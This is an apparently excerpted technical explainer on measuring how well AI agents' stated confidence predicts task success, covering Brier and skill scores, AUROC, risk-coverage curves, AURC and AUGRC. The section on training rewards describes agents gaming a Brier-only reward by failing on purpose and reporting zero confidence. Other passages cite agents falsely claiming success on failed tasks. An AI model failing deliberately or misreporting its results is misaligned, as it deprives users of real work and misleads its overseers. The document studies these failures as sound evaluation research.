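Recalibrating this agent's three reported values can give a skill of at most 0.11. It can't separate the five tasks reported at 0.9 that the agent always solves from the five that it never solves. If the agent had reported 1 on tasks 1 to 5 and 0 on tasks 6 to 10, with the other reports recalibrated as before, the Brier score would have been 0.081 and the skill 0.65.

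Recalibration also looks better here than it would in practice, because the new values come from the same outcomes used to score them. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, avoided this by fitting the mapping on 80% of the attempts and scoring it on the other 20%, repeating the process until they had scored every attempt. They tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on short programming tasks. The models did not state a confidence, so the researchers derived one from the probabilities each model assigned to the words and symbols it wrote.

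Recalibration lowered CodeLlama's Brier score from 0.856 to 0.061 on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. But the model solved only about 7% of these tasks, and always forecasting that rate would have scored almost the same, so the skill score was only 0.001. On MBPP+, a set of introductory problems, recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248, again with a skill score of about 0.001. Recalibration could add almost no skill there because CodeLlama's original confidence averaged nearly the same on programs that passed the tests (0.925) as on programs that failed (0.919).

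The best skill score Rathnasuriya and Yang found across all models, confidence measures and recalibration methods was 0.041. According to Gros and Devanbu, forecasters in other fields conventionally look for at least 0.05. Their own probes reached about 0.2 when predicting which lines of generated code would need repair, so the low skill Rathnasuriya and Yang found may be a limit of their confidence measures rather than of the models. Rathnasuriya and Yang also tested programs written in one go, so their results don't show what skill score an agent that can run its code and read the errors would get.

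### Scoring rules as training rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving it a numerical reward for each attempt. The Brier score suits this purpose because it can be computed on a single attempt, and an agent gets the best expected score by reporting its true chance of success. ECE is unsuitable because it is defined only for a collection of attempts, and an agent can lower it by misreporting its confidence.

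The proof that the Brier score is proper treats the probability of success as fixed, but an agent can influence it. If the reward is the negative Brier score alone, an agent can get the maximum reward by failing on purpose and reporting a success probability of 0. Most agents could do this easily by stopping without doing any work.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a reward of 1 for success:

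reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)².

An honest agent with a chance *p* of success then expects a reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so the agent gains both from trying to succeed and from reporting its chance accurately. Adding the same bonus to the logarithmic score doesn't work, because the logarithmic penalty can outweigh any fixed bonus. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Brier version also fails if the penalty is weighted more heavily than the bonus.

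| Reward | Expected reward for an honest attempt with a 30% chance | Reward for failing on purpose and reporting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Brier score only | −0.21 | 0 |
| Success bonus minus Brier score | 0.09 | 0 |
| Success bonus minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 |
| Success bonus minus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 |

With the logarithmic version, an agent would gain by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues tried rewards with this flaw but found no clear sign that models exploited it. Tan and colleagues found such behaviour on some questions in standard data sets, and showed that rewards designed to prevent it worked.

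Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with their combined reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. It answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only to be correct. Its ECE was 0.03 and its Brier score was 0.21, while the other model scored 0.37 on both. The Brier scores correspond to skills of roughly 0.1 and −0.6, so most of the gain came from better calibration. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and Brier score.

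### Whether the reward has to be proper

Hathidara compared six ways of rewarding confidence, using recorded attempts by an agent on WebShop. The Brier, logarithmic and spherical rewards are proper, and the absolute-error reward is improper. The spherical reward for a confidence *c* is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(*c*² + (1 − *c*)²). A "decision" reward gives credit for committing to attempts that succeed and half as much for abstaining. A "ranking" reward depends only on whether successes get higher confidence than failures.

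| Reward for confidence | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.882 | 0.837–0.921 |
| Brier | 0.864 | 0.822–0.903 |
| Ranking | 0.845 | 0.791–0.894 |
| Absolute error | 0.839 | 0.787–0.887 |
| Logarithmic | 0.828 | 0.770–0.880 |
| Decision | 0.820 | 0.773–0.863 |
| None (task reward only) | 0.559 | 0.479–0.636 |

The intervals for the six rewards overlap, and repeating the training with the Brier reward gave AUROCs from 0.823 to 0.864, so the differences between the six could easily be due to chance. The difference between training with a confidence reward and training without one is much larger. This makes sense because all six give a higher reward for high confidence on successes and low confidence on failures, which is enough to teach an agent to rank successes above failures.

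AUROC depends only on the order of the reported probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that propriety is unimportant. Recalibrating the agent in the running example lowers its Brier score from 0.352 to 0.206 but leaves its AUROC unchanged. Propriety determines which numbers the agent should report. ECE and the Brier score depend on those numbers, but Hathidara gives neither for the six rewards in this comparison.

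An agent that fully learned the absolute-error reward would report only 0 and 1. Suppose it reported 1 on 84% of the steps from successful attempts and 0 on 84% of the steps from failed ones. Its AUROC would be 0.84, in line with the table. But only 7.2% of the recorded WebShop steps came from successful attempts, so only 29% of the steps on which it reported 1 would be from successful attempts. The decision reward has the same weakness, because an agent maximizes it by reporting 1 when the chance of success is above 50% and 0 when it is below.

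The ranking reward does not depend on whether the agent's confidence scores match its probability of success. In a separate WebShop test, an agent trained with this reward for a shorter time had an ECE of 0.185, down from 0.452 without training. That error is still large, given that only 7.4% of the steps came from successful attempts.

There is also some evidence that the choice of proper rule affects the confidence that models report. Tan and colleagues designed some proper rewards that penalise overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. Honest reports earn the highest expected reward under all of them, but the trained models still tended to err in the direction with the lower penalty. To find out how much propriety matters for agents, researchers would need to train them with proper and improper rewards and compare the reliability part of their Brier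 scores.

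## AUROC and risk-coverage curves

The Brier score depends on both the level of an agent's confidence and how well that confidence separates successes from failures. *AUROC* measures only the separation, which is all a user needs to decide which results to check first. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half.

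### Counting pairs

The agent in the running example has 36 successes and 64 failures, which make 36 × 64 = 2,304 pairs of one success and one failure. A pair is in the right order if the success has the higher confidence.

| Successes | Failures with lower confidence | Failures with equal confidence | Failures with higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 at 0.9 | 39 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 at 0.7 | 18 | 21 | 25 |
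| 2 at 0.4 | 0 | 18 | 46 |
| **Pairs** | **1,137** | **850** | **317** |

The bottom row multiplies each count of failures by the number of successes in its row and adds up the column. For example, 25 × 39 + 9 × 18 = 1,137. Therefore

AUROC = (1,137 + ½ × 850) / 2,304 = 0.678.

This agent states the same confidence on all five attempts at a task, so all 1,137 correctly ordered pairs compare attempts at different tasks, and its within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5.

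AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers the acceptance threshold step by step and plots the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted. In the example, a threshold of 0.8 accepts 69% of the successes and 39% of the failures, and a threshold of 0.5 accepts 94% and 72%. The area under the straight lines joining these points to the corners is 0.678, the same value as the pair count gives.

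An AUROC of 1 means that every success ranks above every failure, and values below 0.5 mean that failures tend to get higher confidence than successes. The agent that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at 0.6 confidence and 60% of those at 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.38. A user who knew this could reverse the ranking and get an AUROC of 0.62.

AUROC does sometimes fall below 0.5. Hathidara compared agents' stated confidence with word-level certainty, a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities were on particular words as it wrote. Before calibration training, word-level certainty predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, its AUROC was 0.399 in the text game TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, because word-level certainty had become highest on steps from failed attempts. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, in the dashboard for the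 study by Rabanser and colleagues, lists an AUROC of 0.411 for that older model's stated confidence.

### Why ties need half credit

If ties get no credit, the AUROC in the example falls from 0.678 to 1,137 / 2,304 = 0.493, which makes the agent look unable to recognise its failures. If ties get full credit, it rises to 0.862. The difference is large because the agent uses only three values, so 37% of the pairs tie. Any agent that repeats a few round numbers has the same problem.

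Giving tied pairs no credit would also reward meaningless decimals. Suppose the agent added a tiny random amount to each report, writing 0.9003 or 0.8998 instead of 0.9. About half of the tied pairs would fall into the right order by luck, and the strict count would rise from 0.493 to about 0.678, although the agent would know no more than before. With half credit, the expected result is 0.678 with or without the random amounts.

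The formula printed in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure. But Princeton University's *Methodology* page, which describes the metrics their evaluation framework computes, adds half of the tied pairs. The published scores therefore probably include half credit for ties, and anyone who implements the printed formula could get much lower values for an agent that repeats a few confidence values.

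Giving tied pairs half credit can hide a complete lack of data. In one of Hathidara's experiments, the model did not learn to write a readable confidence value under PPO, a training method. Unreadable reports all became 0.5, so every pair tied and the AUROC was 0.500 in both runs. An agent that gave a confident but useless estimate each time could get the same score. Publishing the share of tied pairs next to the AUROC would help readers notice either problem.

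Some ties also lose information. Each of the 25 successes at tasks 1 to 5 ties with each of the 25 failures at tasks 6 to 10, which accounts for 625 of the 850 ties. If the agent had reported 0.95 on tasks 1 to 5 and 0.9 on tasks 6 to 10, its AUROC would have been 0.81.

### AUROC for a yes/no claim

A claim of success has only two values, so it can be treated as a confidence of 1 or 0. As before, let *s* be the share of successes that the agent claims and *f* the share of failures that it claims. A pair is in the right order if the agent claims the success and not the failure, which happens in a share *s*(1 − *f*) of pairs. It ties if the agent claims both or neither. Adding the first share to half of the second gives

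AUROC = (*s* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

The AUROC of a yes/no claim is the average of the true-claim rate and one minus the false-claim rate. With 0.5 as the threshold for a claim, the example gives (34/36 + 18/64) / 2 = 0.613. This is lower than 0.678 because the yes/no claim no longer separates attempts at 0.9 from those at 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the result is 0.652.

The same formula works for agents that never state a probability, and it gives 0.5 for an agent that always claims success. In Zeng and colleagues' coding tasks, agents gave clean reports on 73% of the steps that passed and 52% of those that failed, so the AUROC of a clean report is (0.73 + 0.48) / 2 = 0.605. In Advani's AppWorld data, agents claimed success on every task they completed and on 75.8% of those they failed, which gives 0.62.

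These two results are close even though 57% of the clean reports were false, compared with 71% of the AppWorld claims. Unlike a precision-recall curve, AUROC does not depend directly on how common failures are, so a user can't infer from it how often claims are wrong.

### AUROC can't reveal overconfidence

Because only the order of the reports affects AUROC, recalibrating the agent in the example leaves it at 0.678. It would also be 0.678 if the agent had reported 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. (A recalibration method that merges neighbouring values creates new ties, which can change the AUROC.)

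Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.75 for 15 agents on GAIA and τ-bench. The two agents that share the lowest AUROC differ greatly in how closely their confidence matches their success rate. One succeeds on 80.0% of its attempts, the highest rate in the table, and its calibration score of 0.80 corresponds to an ECE of 0.20. The other succeeds on 27.9% and has an ECE of 0.57.

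The table also shows that a capable agent can be poor at recognising its failures. The agent with the second-lowest success rate in the top five, 74.6%, has the highest AUROC, at 0.75, and the best calibration. On τ-bench's airline tasks, AUROC and calibration both seem to have improved between two OpenAI models. Princeton University's *taubench airline* pages give an AUROC of 0.567 and an ECE of 0.27 for GPT-5.2, and 0.720 and 0.11 for GPT-5.5. Some of this difference may be due to chance because there are few airline tasks.

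Because AUROC ignores the level, it can compare stated confidence with signals that aren't probabilities, such as Hathidara's word-level certainty or the number of errors in a log. To use the Brier score, someone would first have to convert those signals into probabilities.

Confidence scores that rank results well can be useful even if the scores themselves are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with high discrimination and poor calibration can still support selective automation, where the user accepts the half of the results in which the agent is most confident and sends the rest to a person. The user needs a risk-coverage curve to know how many failures to expect in the accepted half.

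### Building the risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* plots *risk*, the failure rate among accepted attempts, against *coverage*, the share of attempts accepted. Attempts are accepted in order of confidence, starting with the highest.

The evaluator first accepts the 50 attempts with confidence 0.9, of which 25 failed, so coverage is 50% and risk is 50%. Adding the 30 attempts at 0.7 raises coverage to 80% and risk to 46/80 = 57.5%. Accepting everything gives 100% coverage and 64% risk. The earlier table of confidence thresholds contains the same acceptance and failure rates, but the curve makes them comparable between agents that use the confidence scale differently. For example, subtracting 0.3 from every reported confidence leaves the curve unchanged.

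For coverage levels between these points, the evaluator must accept only some of the attempts in a group with equal confidence. Choosing them at random gives an expected risk of 50% at any coverage up to 50%.

As with equal-mass bins, software that leaves ties in their original order can give misleading results. If the 100 attempts are stored in task order, the first 25 are all successes from tasks 1 to 5, and the curve shows a risk of 0% at a coverage of 25%. If they are stored in reverse order, the first 25 are all failures from tasks 6 to 10, and the risk is 100%. Evaluators should use the expected risk under random tie-breaking, or mark only the points where a whole group has been accepted.

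A risk is easier to judge next to the best and worst that the agent's success rate would permit without bad ordering.

| Coverage | Agent in the example | Perfect order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 0% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 28% | 64% |
| 80% | 57.5% | 55% | 64% |
| 100% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

At 80% coverage, the agent's failure rate is close to that of a perfect order, but this is little evidence of its ability to recognise failures. It has only 36 successes, so any 80 accepted attempts must include at least 44 failures. At 20% coverage, half of the agent's accepted attempts fail, whereas a perfect order would include no failures.

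### Reading the curve at one point

*Failure rate at fixed coverage* is the risk when the user accepts a set share of the attempts. It suits a team that can check only some attempts. If reviewers can inspect 50 of every 100, the team needs to know how many of the other 50 will be wrong. In the example, 25 of those 50 are wrong.

*Coverage at fixed failure rate* is the largest share of attempts that the user can accept without exceeding a given risk. It suits an operator who has to meet a standard, such as at most 5% of unchecked refunds being wrong, and wants to know how much of the work the agent can do alone. The agent in the example has a risk of 50% even on its most confident attempts, so its coverage is zero for any limit below 50%. With a limit of 60%, it could do 80% of the work alone.

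The word "largest" matters because the curve can fall as well as rise. If an agent's most confident attempt failed, the curve starts at 100% risk and falls as successes join the accepted set. An operator who stopped at the first point above the limit would accept nothing, even though a larger set might meet the limit.

Both figures describe past attempts. An operator who applies the rule to new attempts as they arrive has no finished batch to take a share of, so they need a confidence threshold. They also have to assume that the agent will report confidence the same way it did before. If they choose the threshold that looks best on one set of attempts, the risk measured on that set understates the later risk, so it is safer to measure risk on a second set.

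Hathidara reports two kinds of success rate at fixed coverage. The first covers the 10% or 25% of steps with the highest confidence. The second covers the half of the tasks on which the agent's early confidence was highest, as if the agent attempted only those. In the running example, that half is tasks 1 to 10, and attempting only those would raise the success rate from 36% to 50%.

### Equal AUROC, different curves

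Two agents can have the same AUROC and be useful to different people. Suppose each makes 100 attempts and succeeds on 50.

Agent A can recognise some of its successes. It reports a confidence of 1 on 20 attempts, all of which succeed, and 0.375 on the other 80, of which 30 succeed. Agent B can recognise some of its failures. It reports a confidence of 0 on 20 attempts, all of which fail, and 0.625 on the other 80, of which 50 succeed.

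Each agent has 2,500 pairs of a success and a failure. Of these, 1,000 are in the right order and 1,500 tie, so both agents have an AUROC of 0.70. Both are also perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, and have a Brier score of 0.1875. Their risk-coverage curves differ even though all three of these metrics are the same.

| Coverage | Risk, agent A | Risk, agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 37.5% |
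| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 46.9% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Agent A is better for someone who wants to leave a fifth of the results unchecked, because none of those will be wrong, while agent B is better for someone who plans to use most of the results and discard the worst. For claims of task success, the claims made with the most confidence usually matter more, because people stop checking those.

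Hathidara's trained agents show a similar mismatch. After calibration training on recorded attempts, the AUROC of step confidence was 0.681 on ALFWorld and 0.850 on WebShop. But in both environments, the most confident 10% of steps contained about 43% of all the steps from successful attempts, or about 4.3 times as many as a random 10% would. WebShop's higher AUROC must come from better ranking below the top tenth, which wouldn't help an operator who acts only on the top tenth.

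Risk can also be high even when the multiple is large. If about 7% of steps came from successful attempts, as in the recorded WebShop data, a multiple of 4.3 means that roughly 70% of the most confident steps still came from failed attempts.

### The area under the risk-coverage curve

Researchers comparing many methods often want one number that summarizes the whole curve. The area under the risk-coverage curve (*AURC*) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) traces AURC to a 2018 paper by Geifman and colleagues and describes it as the most common summary of its kind.

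With random tie-breaking, the agent in the example has an AURC of 0.535. Random order would give 0.64, the overall failure rate, and perfect order would give 0.272. (These figures treat coverage as continuous. Averaging the risk over the 100 possible cut-offs gives 0.536, 0.64 and 0.275.) Tie-breaking affects the AURC even more than it affects a single point on the curve. The same reports could yield any AURC from 0.34 to 0.72, depending on how the software ordered the ties.

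Even a perfect order has an AURC above zero, because high coverage forces the user to accept failures. *Excess AURC* subtracts this unavoidable part:

excess AURC = AURC − AURC of the perfect order = 0.535 − 0.272 = 0.263.

Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering and is meant to measure only how well confidence orders the attempts, but it still depends on the success rate, as Traub and colleagues note, citing earlier work. An agent whose confidence is pure noise has an excess AURC of 0.368 if it succeeds on 36% of its attempts and 0.095 if it succeeds on 90%. The second score is nearly four times better, even though confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

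Princeton University's evaluation framework corrects for this by dividing the agent's excess AURC by that of a random order and subtracting the result from 1. The score is 1 for perfect order and 0 for random order. In the example, it is 1 − 0.263/0.368 = 0.29. An agent that ranks all its failures first does worse than random order, although the methodology page describes random order as the worst case. In the example, such an agent would have an AURC of 0.93 and a score of −0.78, unless the software cuts off negative values. The framework's overall rating of predictability uses the Brier score instead of this score.

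### Whether AURC gives too much weight to the top

Traub and colleagues' main criticism is that AURC depends too heavily on a few confident failures. A failure in first place belongs to every accepted set. It makes up all of a set of one attempt, half of a set of two, a third of a set of three, and so on. With 100 attempts, it therefore adds

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / 100 = 0.052

to the AURC. A failure in 50th place adds only (1/50 + 1/51 + … + 1/100) / 100 = 0.007, so one failure at the top counts as much as seven in the middle.

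"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" proposes *AUGRC*, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. At each coverage, *generalized risk* is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all attempts, including rejected ones, which equals the false-trust rate. Because the denominator is the same at every coverage, each failure adds to AUGRC in proportion to the number of accepted sets that contain it.

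| Place of the failure among 100 attempts | Adds to AURC | Adds to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| 10th | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| 50th | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 100th | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

This difference can reverse a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues compared two ways of scoring an image classifier's confidence. One had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than the other, but a worse AURC. It had made 446 errors, and four of them, near the top of its confidence ranking, were the main reason for its worse AURC. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Across six data sets and 13 confidence scores, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the data sets.

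The labelling problem also applies to agents. If an outcome check marks a successful attempt in which the agent was highly confident as a failure, the labelling error appears near the top of the confidence ranking, where AURC gives errors the most weight.

### What AUGRC measures

The agent in the example has an AUGRC of 0.279, compared with 0.32 for random order and 0.205 for perfect order. If the confidence of one randomly drawn attempt is used as the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that a second randomly drawn attempt failed and the user accepts it anyway, with ties decided by a coin flip.

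This also explains its exact relation to AUROC and the success rate *p*. If both attempts failed, which has probability (1 − *p*)², the second has the higher confidence half the time. If the first succeeded and the second failed, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), the failure has the higher confidence in a share 1 − AUROC of cases. Adding the two gives

AUGRC = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − AUROC) + ½(1 − *p*)²
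= 0.2304 × 0.322 + ½ × 0.4096 = 0.279.

Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC slightly differently, as the chance that, of two random attempts, either both failed or only one failed and it had the higher confidence. That chance is 0.558 in the example, twice the AUGRC, because their description doesn't specify which attempt sets the threshold.

Under this formula, AUGRC always improves when the success rate or the AUROC rises and the other stays the same, whereas AURC may not. But AUGRC adds no information beyond those two metrics. In the example, 0.205 of the 0.279 comes from the failure rate and would remain even if the agent ranked its attempts perfectly.

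Agents A and B therefore have the same AUGRC, 0.20. Their AURCs differ, at 0.30 and 0.39, because agent A's most confident results are all correct and more than a third of agent B's are wrong. AURC's extra weight on the most confident results is a fault if a few doubtful labels cause the difference, but a user may want it if the failures are genuine and nobody will check those results.

Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC for comparing methods in general, before anyone has chosen a threshold. They accept that ordinary risk at a fixed threshold is the right metric for a particular application. When some levels of coverage will never occur, they suggest restricting the area to the relevant part of the curve. For example, if the user will accept at most half of the attempts, the area under the generalized curve up to 50% coverage is 0.028 for agent A and 0.047 for agent B.

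## Comparing agents when success rates differ

Most of the metrics so far depend partly on how often the agent succeeds. This makes it hard to compare two agents if one is more capable or attempted easier tasks.

Consider an agent that claims success with 0.95 confidence on every attempt, first on easy tasks and then on hard ones.

| Metric | Easy tasks (95% succeed) | Hard tasks (20% succeed) |
|---|---|---|
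| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0.75 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.7225 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | −3.5 |
| Share of claims that are false | 5% | 80% |
| Share of failures claimed as successes | 100% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent reports the same confidence on every task in both sets. It is calibrated on the easy tasks only because that number happens to match its success rate there, and it flags no failures on either set. An agent that always said 0.2 instead would have an ECE of 0 on the hard tasks and 0.75 on the easy ones.

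Real results show the same effect. According to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, the model at its highest reasoning setting succeeded on 67.7% of attempts at the 26 clean airline tasks in τ-bench, with an ECE of 0.19. On all 50 tasks, including the faulty ones, its success rate was 51.6% and its ECE was 0.32. If the agent was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was the success rate plus the ECE, or 0.87 on the clean tasks and 0.84 on the full set. In that case, its confidence hardly changed, and the ECE rose mainly because the success rate fell.

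### Which numbers carry over to other tasks

Suppose an agent reports a 0.8 probability of success on 80% of its successes and 20% of its failures, and 0.2 on all other attempts. On tasks where half of its attempts succeed, it is perfectly calibrated. If it keeps the same reporting rates on tasks where only 10% succeed, it reports 0.8 on 26 of every 100 attempts, of which 8 succeed, and 0.2 on the other 74, of which 2 succeed. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.26, but the AUROC is 0.80 on both sets.

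When the success rate changes but the distributions of an agent's reports on successes and on failures don't, its AUROC, the share of successes it claims and the share of failures it claims as successes stay the same, but its calibration can't. An operator who knows both success rates can correct each report by multiplying its odds by the new odds of success divided by the old. Here, a report of 0.8 means odds of 4, and the odds of success fall from 1 to 1/9. The corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 0.44, or a 31% chance, which matches 8 out of 26.

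The condition often doesn't hold, because harder tasks may produce failures that are harder to notice. AUROC also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks, gives each a 0.95 probability of success and succeeds on 95, then attempts 100 hard tasks, gives each a probability of 0.2 and succeeds on 20. Its AUROC is 0.5 on each set but 0.88 on the two combined, because it can tell easy tasks from hard ones. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty can therefore make an agent seem better at recognising failure than a uniform benchmark would.

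AUROC and the two claim rates can be compared across task sets, but only cautiously. The gap, the ECE, the raw Brier score, the share of claims that are false and the area under the risk-coverage curve describe an agent only on the task set used to measure them. They may still be the most useful numbers for a user whose work resembles that set.

### Results by difficulty level

Evaluators can compute each metric separately for easy and hard tasks. GAIA, for example, has three difficulty levels, based on how many steps and tools a task needs. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and discrimination were both modestly worse on harder GAIA tasks on average, though models varied considerably.

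To get a single figure, an evaluator can average each agent's ECE across difficulty levels, using the same weights for every agent. Suppose two agents each have an ECE of 0.10 on easy tasks and 0.40 on hard ones. If one attempts 80% easy tasks and the other 20%, weighting by attempts gives averages of 0.16 and 0.34. Weighting the two levels equally gives 0.25 for both agents.

The difficulty levels have to come from something other than the agent's own results. If an evaluator labeled every task the agent solved "easy", the easy level would contain only successes, and AUROC would be undefined there.

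### What the skill score leaves in

On any task set, a positive Brier skill score means that the agent's forecasts were better than a constant forecast of its success rate.

The size of a negative score is harder to compare. An agent that always reports a number 4 percentage points below its success rate has a skill of −0.006 if it succeeds half the time and −0.16 if it succeeds 99% of the time. The squared error is the same in both cases, but the score divides it by *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 25 times smaller in the second. On task sets that are nearly all easy or all hard, the reliability part of the Brier score should appear next to the skill score.

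### Class-balanced Brier scores

A *class-balanced Brier score* gives successes and failures equal weight, however many there are of each. The evaluator computes the mean squared error separately for successes and failures, then averages the two. The agent that always says 0.95 gets (0.05² + 0.95²)/2 = 0.45 on both easy and hard tasks. This is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 0.5, so even on easy tasks the score now shows that the agent doesn't recognise its failures.

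In the running example, the mean squared error is 0.049 on the 36 successes and 0.522 on the 64 failures, and the balanced score is 0.286. The first two figures are useful on their own because they show that nearly all of the agent's error comes from confident reports on failed attempts.

However, a balanced score no longer rewards an agent for reporting the probability it believes. If an attempt has a chance *q* of success and the overall success rate is *p*, the report with the best expected balanced score has odds of

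[*q*/(1 − *q*)] / [*p*/(1 − *p*)].

On tasks with a 95% success rate, an agent that believes an attempt has a 90% chance of success gets the best expected score by reporting 32%. If it believes the chance is 95%, it should report 50%.

Balancing can therefore rank miscalibrated reports above calibrated ones. The recalibrated reports in the running example, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, have a balanced score of 0.236. Replacing them with 0.64, 0.43 and 0.16, the values given by the formula, lowers the balanced score to 0.219 but raises the ordinary Brier score from 0.206 to 0.222. A balanced score is useful for checking whether reports are poor on the rarer outcome despite a good average, but it is a bad training reward for an agent whose numbers people will read as probabilities. When one outcome is rare, the balanced score also depends heavily on a few attempts. With five failures in 100 attempts, those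 five determine half of the score.

### Precision-recall area

When failures are rare, an agent can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 fail. It reports low confidence on 100 attempts, including 16 of the failures, and high confidence on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.86, but 84 of the 100 low-confidence attempts succeeded.

A *precision-recall curve* shows this. With failure as the target class, the evaluator flags attempts in order of confidence, starting with the lowest. *Precision* is the share of flagged attempts that failed, and *recall* is the share of all failures that have been flagged. The area under the curve is the average precision over all levels of recall. If confidence is unrelated to success, the expected precision equals the failure rate at every point, so the chance level for the area is also the failure rate.

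For the agent with 20 failures, the precision is 16% for the first 80% of the failures and 2% for the rest, so the area is 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.13. This is well above the chance level of 0.02, but low enough that a reviewer should expect most flagged attempts to have succeeded. With success as the target class, the same reports would give an area of 0.994, which is high mainly because the chance level is 0.98.

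In the running example, flagging the attempts at 0.4 gives a precision of 18/20 = 90% and finds 28% of the failures. Adding those at 0.7 gives 39/50 = 78% and 61%, and flagging everything gives 64% and 100%. The area, using the precision reached at the end of each group of ties, is

0.281 × 0.90 + 0.328 × 0.78 + 0.391 × 0.64 = 0.76,

compared with a chance level of 0.64.

Precision-recall areas from sets with different failure rates aren't comparable. In the example with 1,000 attempts, the agent's area was 0.13. If half of the attempts had failed and the agent had doubted the same shares of successes and failures, its area would have been 0.82. Subtracting the chance level doesn't fix this, since the results would still differ, at 0.11 and 0.32. The area is best for comparing two sources of confidence on the same attempts. Anyone who reports it should name the target class and the failure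 rate.

### Whether newer agents are better calibrated

In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models released between April 2024 and December 2025, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2. Calibration improved in the newer models, and Claude models were among the best calibrated, but discrimination on GAIA mostly got worse.

Newer models also succeed more often, which alone could explain their better calibration. If an agent always sounds about 90% sure, its ECE falls as its success rate rises towards 90%, without any change in how it judges its work.

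The τ-bench results allow a rough test of this. The size of the overconfidence gap never exceeds the ECE, so an agent's mean confidence is at most its success rate plus its ECE. It equals that sum if the agent is overconfident at every confidence level. The table covers the clean airline tasks and adds figures from Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5* pages to those for the models already mentioned.

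| Model | Success rate | ECE | Success rate + ECE | ECE if it always said 0.88 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 42.3% | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 67.7% | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.72 |

The success rate nearly quadruples from the top row to the bottom, but the sum of the success rate and the ECE stays between 0.87 and 0.91. If every agent had always reported a confidence of 0.88, each agent's ECE would be within 0.03 of its actual value. The top-ranked agent on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench also fits this pattern, with a success rate of 83.1% and an ECE of 0.07.

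The rising success rate on these tasks is enough to explain the better calibration, assuming the agents were overconfident rather than underconfident. Rabanser and colleagues describe all of their agents on τ-bench as severely overconfident, which supports this assumption for the three models in the table that they tested at the time. The assumption is less certain for GPT-5.5, a later addition, whose mean confidence could be anywhere from 0.69 to 0.91.

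However, the AUROCs rise from slightly below chance for the two Haiku models to above 0.7 for the last two rows, which a constant confidence report can't explain. The newer agents may report as much confidence on average as the older ones, but they seem better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures.

The success rate also affects the study's overall rating of predictability, which is 1 minus the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability metrics to be separate from capability, but they adjust only their consistency metric for the success rate, not this rating. If an agent always reported 0.88 confidence, its rating would rise from 0.38 to 0.83 as its success rate rose from 20.5% to 79.5%. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 have those success rates, and their ratings are 0.38 and 0.84.

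### The same test on GAIA

On GAIA, differences in success rate explain less of the difference in ECE. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA covers 15 agents. The five least successful have an average success rate of 25.5% and an average ECE of 0.44, while the five most successful average 72.0% and 0.16. If all of these agents had the same average confidence and were overconfident at every confidence level, the average ECE of the more successful group would be lower by about 0.47, the difference in success rates, but it is lower by only 0.28.

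Agents with similar success rates can have very different ECEs. Four agents succeed on between 30% and 35% of their attempts, and their ECEs range from 0.19 to 0.40. Two others succeed on 68.5% and 73.3%, with ECEs of 0.03 and 0.24. Such small differences in success rate can't account for these gaps in ECE, so how the agents report confidence must matter as well.

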